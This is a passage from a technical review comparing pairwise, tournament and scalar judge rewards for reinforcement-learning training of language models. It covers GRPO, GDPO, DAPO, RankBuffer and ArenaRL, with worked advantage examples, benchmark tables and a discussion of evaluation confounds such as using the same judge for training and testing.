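Suppose two responses are graded on two pass-or-fail criteria. If the first response fails both and the second passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second response passes both. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. But GDPO doesn't distinguish between the responses if each passes the criterion that the other fails, because the normalised rewards cancel out and both advantages are zero.

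GDPO did better than GRPO when Liu and colleagues tested it on tool use, mathematics and programming. The training set-up of Yang and colleagues suggests one reason it might also help with long reports. In addition to a quality reward, each report received a format reward of 1 if it followed the required layout and 0 if it didn't, and the two rewards had the same nominal weight. A judge's quality scores often fall within a narrow range, so one formatting failure can outweigh the differences between them.

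Suppose the judge scores eight reports between 0.70 and 0.80, and one of the weakest also has the wrong format. The last column shows the result when the same quality scores are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as in the tournament method.

| Reports | Judge's score | Format reward | Advantage | Advantage after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two best | 0.80 | 1 | +0.52 | +1.13 |
| Three in the middle | 0.75 | 1 | +0.38 | +0.31 |
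| Two weak | 0.70 | 1 | +0.23 | −0.51 |
| One weak, wrong format | 0.70 | 0 | −2.63 | −2.15 |

With the original scores, the update reinforces all seven correctly formatted reports, including the two weak ones. Stretching the scores makes the update discourage the weak ones, even though the judge's assessments are the same and it hasn't compared any reports.

Tournament rewards always cover the full range from 0 to 1, and win rates usually come close. The single score and the ordinary rubric average were not stretched to fill that range, so part of the advantage of comparison in this study may have come from giving quality more weight relative to format. GDPO would correct the same imbalance if it normalised the format reward separately, as Liu and colleagues did in their tool-use experiments. The effect should fade as formatting failures become rare. Training a policy on stretched single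 scores would show how large the effect was, although stretching also magnifies the noise in those scores.

### GDPO on general prompts

A later controlled test was less favourable to GDPO. *RankBuffer* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 general prompts, again with a fixed judge and fixed criteria for each prompt.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench v2 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
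| None | 31.11 | 9.30 | 37.23 | 62.49 |
| Scores, GRPO | 72.73 | 27.50 | 46.57 | 65.42 |
| Scores, no division | 56.15 | 18.90 | 44.32 | 63.37 |
| Scores, GDPO | 64.35 | 20.10 | 45.14 | 64.94 |
| Scores, DAPO | 74.22 | 26.60 | 46.83 | 66.13 |
| RankBuffer | 82.80 | 30.20 | 48.79 | 67.27 |

GDPO did worse than plain GRPO on all four benchmarks, so normalising each criterion separately is not a reliable fix. Like GPRL, GDPO can magnify noise in criteria on which the responses hardly differ. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every response gets the same reward, was the best scalar method on three of the four benchmarks. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation made the results much worse, although it helped in two studies described earlier.

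RankBuffer beat every scalar method on all four benchmarks, but its lead over DAPO was 8.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and only 1.1 points on WritingBench. The method keeps an ordered list of earlier responses to each prompt, starting with four. The judge places each new response on the list and compares new responses with one another only when they land in the same gap. The final order determines the rewards. RankBuffer came close to the results of the strongest rival ranking method with less than half the judge tokens.

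One version built the list from the policy's own responses and froze it after the first epoch. It averaged 56.5 over the four benchmarks, close to the main version's 57.3. Placing a response on a fixed list is similar to scoring it on a scale with an example for every mark. Some of the benefit of comparison may therefore come from giving the judge a stable scale, although *RankBuffer* found that the final ranking within each gap also mattered.

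The same judge supplied the training rewards and scored all four benchmarks. The results therefore show that ranking is a better way to train a policy to produce outputs that this judge scores highly, but this doesn't necessarily make the policy better.

### Travel plans, research reports and long-form writing

ArenaRL reports the largest gaps between pairwise and scalar rewards. Zhang and colleagues found that scoring noise could be as large as the spread within a group, then tested their seeded tournament on three kinds of task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on demonstrations, then trained it with reinforcement learning.

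| Training | Travel planning, win rate | Research, win rate | Research, valid answers | Writing, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| Scores, GRPO | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| Scores, GSPO | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.0 |
| Seeded tournament | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

(GSPO is a variant of GRPO. The win rates are against fixed answers from strong commercial models.)

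The research win rates count only valid answers, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on only 17 of the 100 test questions. The models often reached the length limit before finishing a report, and the largest effect of tournament training was that they learned to finish. A program can check whether a report is complete, so teaching this doesn't require a pairwise or scalar judge.

The judge for the scalar methods, GRPO and GSPO, also had less information. It scored only the answer, while the tournament judge also read the policy's reasoning and tool use. In travel planning and research, a badly chosen search may not be apparent from the answer alone, so part of the tournament's advantage on these tasks comes from its judge seeing more of the policy's work.

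Tournament training's gains are smaller in writing, which doesn't involve tools, but still substantial. In WritingBench's literature and arts category, tournament training scored 75.0 and GRPO scored 66.8. On LongBench-Write, which tests very long texts, they scored 93.8 and 87.0. Both methods scored 79.1 on open-ended questions, where Zhang and colleagues suggest the model's knowledge was the main limit.

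They also compared five ways of organising the comparisons in travel planning, using groups of eight:

| Design | Comparisons per group | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each response against one anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (opponents with equal records) | About 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The test had only 250 requests, so a gap of two or three points could be due to chance. Group size made a bigger difference. The seeded knockout's win rate rose from 20.8% with groups of two to 32.5% with groups of eight and 41.8% with groups of 16. Larger groups give the policy a better chance of producing an attempt worth imitating, which would also help a scalar method if its scores could identify the best one.

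Qwen3-Max supplied the training rewards and was also one of the two test judges for travel planning and research. The other was Claude 4 Sonnet, and the published win rates average the two judges' results. Human and LLM verdicts on these tasks agreed 73.9% of the time, so the gains probably don't come only from matching Qwen3-Max's preferences. Win rates from Claude's verdicts alone would make this clearer.

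### How much could better scores recover?

Tournament-GRPO and RankBuffer come closest to isolating the effect of comparison because they hold the policy and the judge fixed. In both studies, ordinary scores captured only part of what the judge could tell about the responses. Much of that loss seems to come from scores that are too coarse or badly normalised, and comparing responses is only one way to fix it. GDPO fixed it for research reports but not for general prompts. Neither Tournament-GRPO nor RankBuffer tested the simpler fixes described earlier, such as averaging several scores or converting separate scores into win rates.

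Using one judge for both training and testing makes the question harder to settle. A more effective reward trains the policy to match more of the judge's preferences, including its mistaken ones, so the policy will score higher with that judge even if readers notice no improvement. This problem affects all of RankBuffer's results, the second-epoch results of Yang and colleagues, and half of the verdicts on ArenaRL's travel plans and research reports. Only Jia and colleagues and Li and colleagues had people compare a policy trained on pairwise rewards with one trained on scalar rewards. Most of Jia and colleagues' comparisons ended in ties, and Li and colleagues used a scalar reward model that was barely better than chance.
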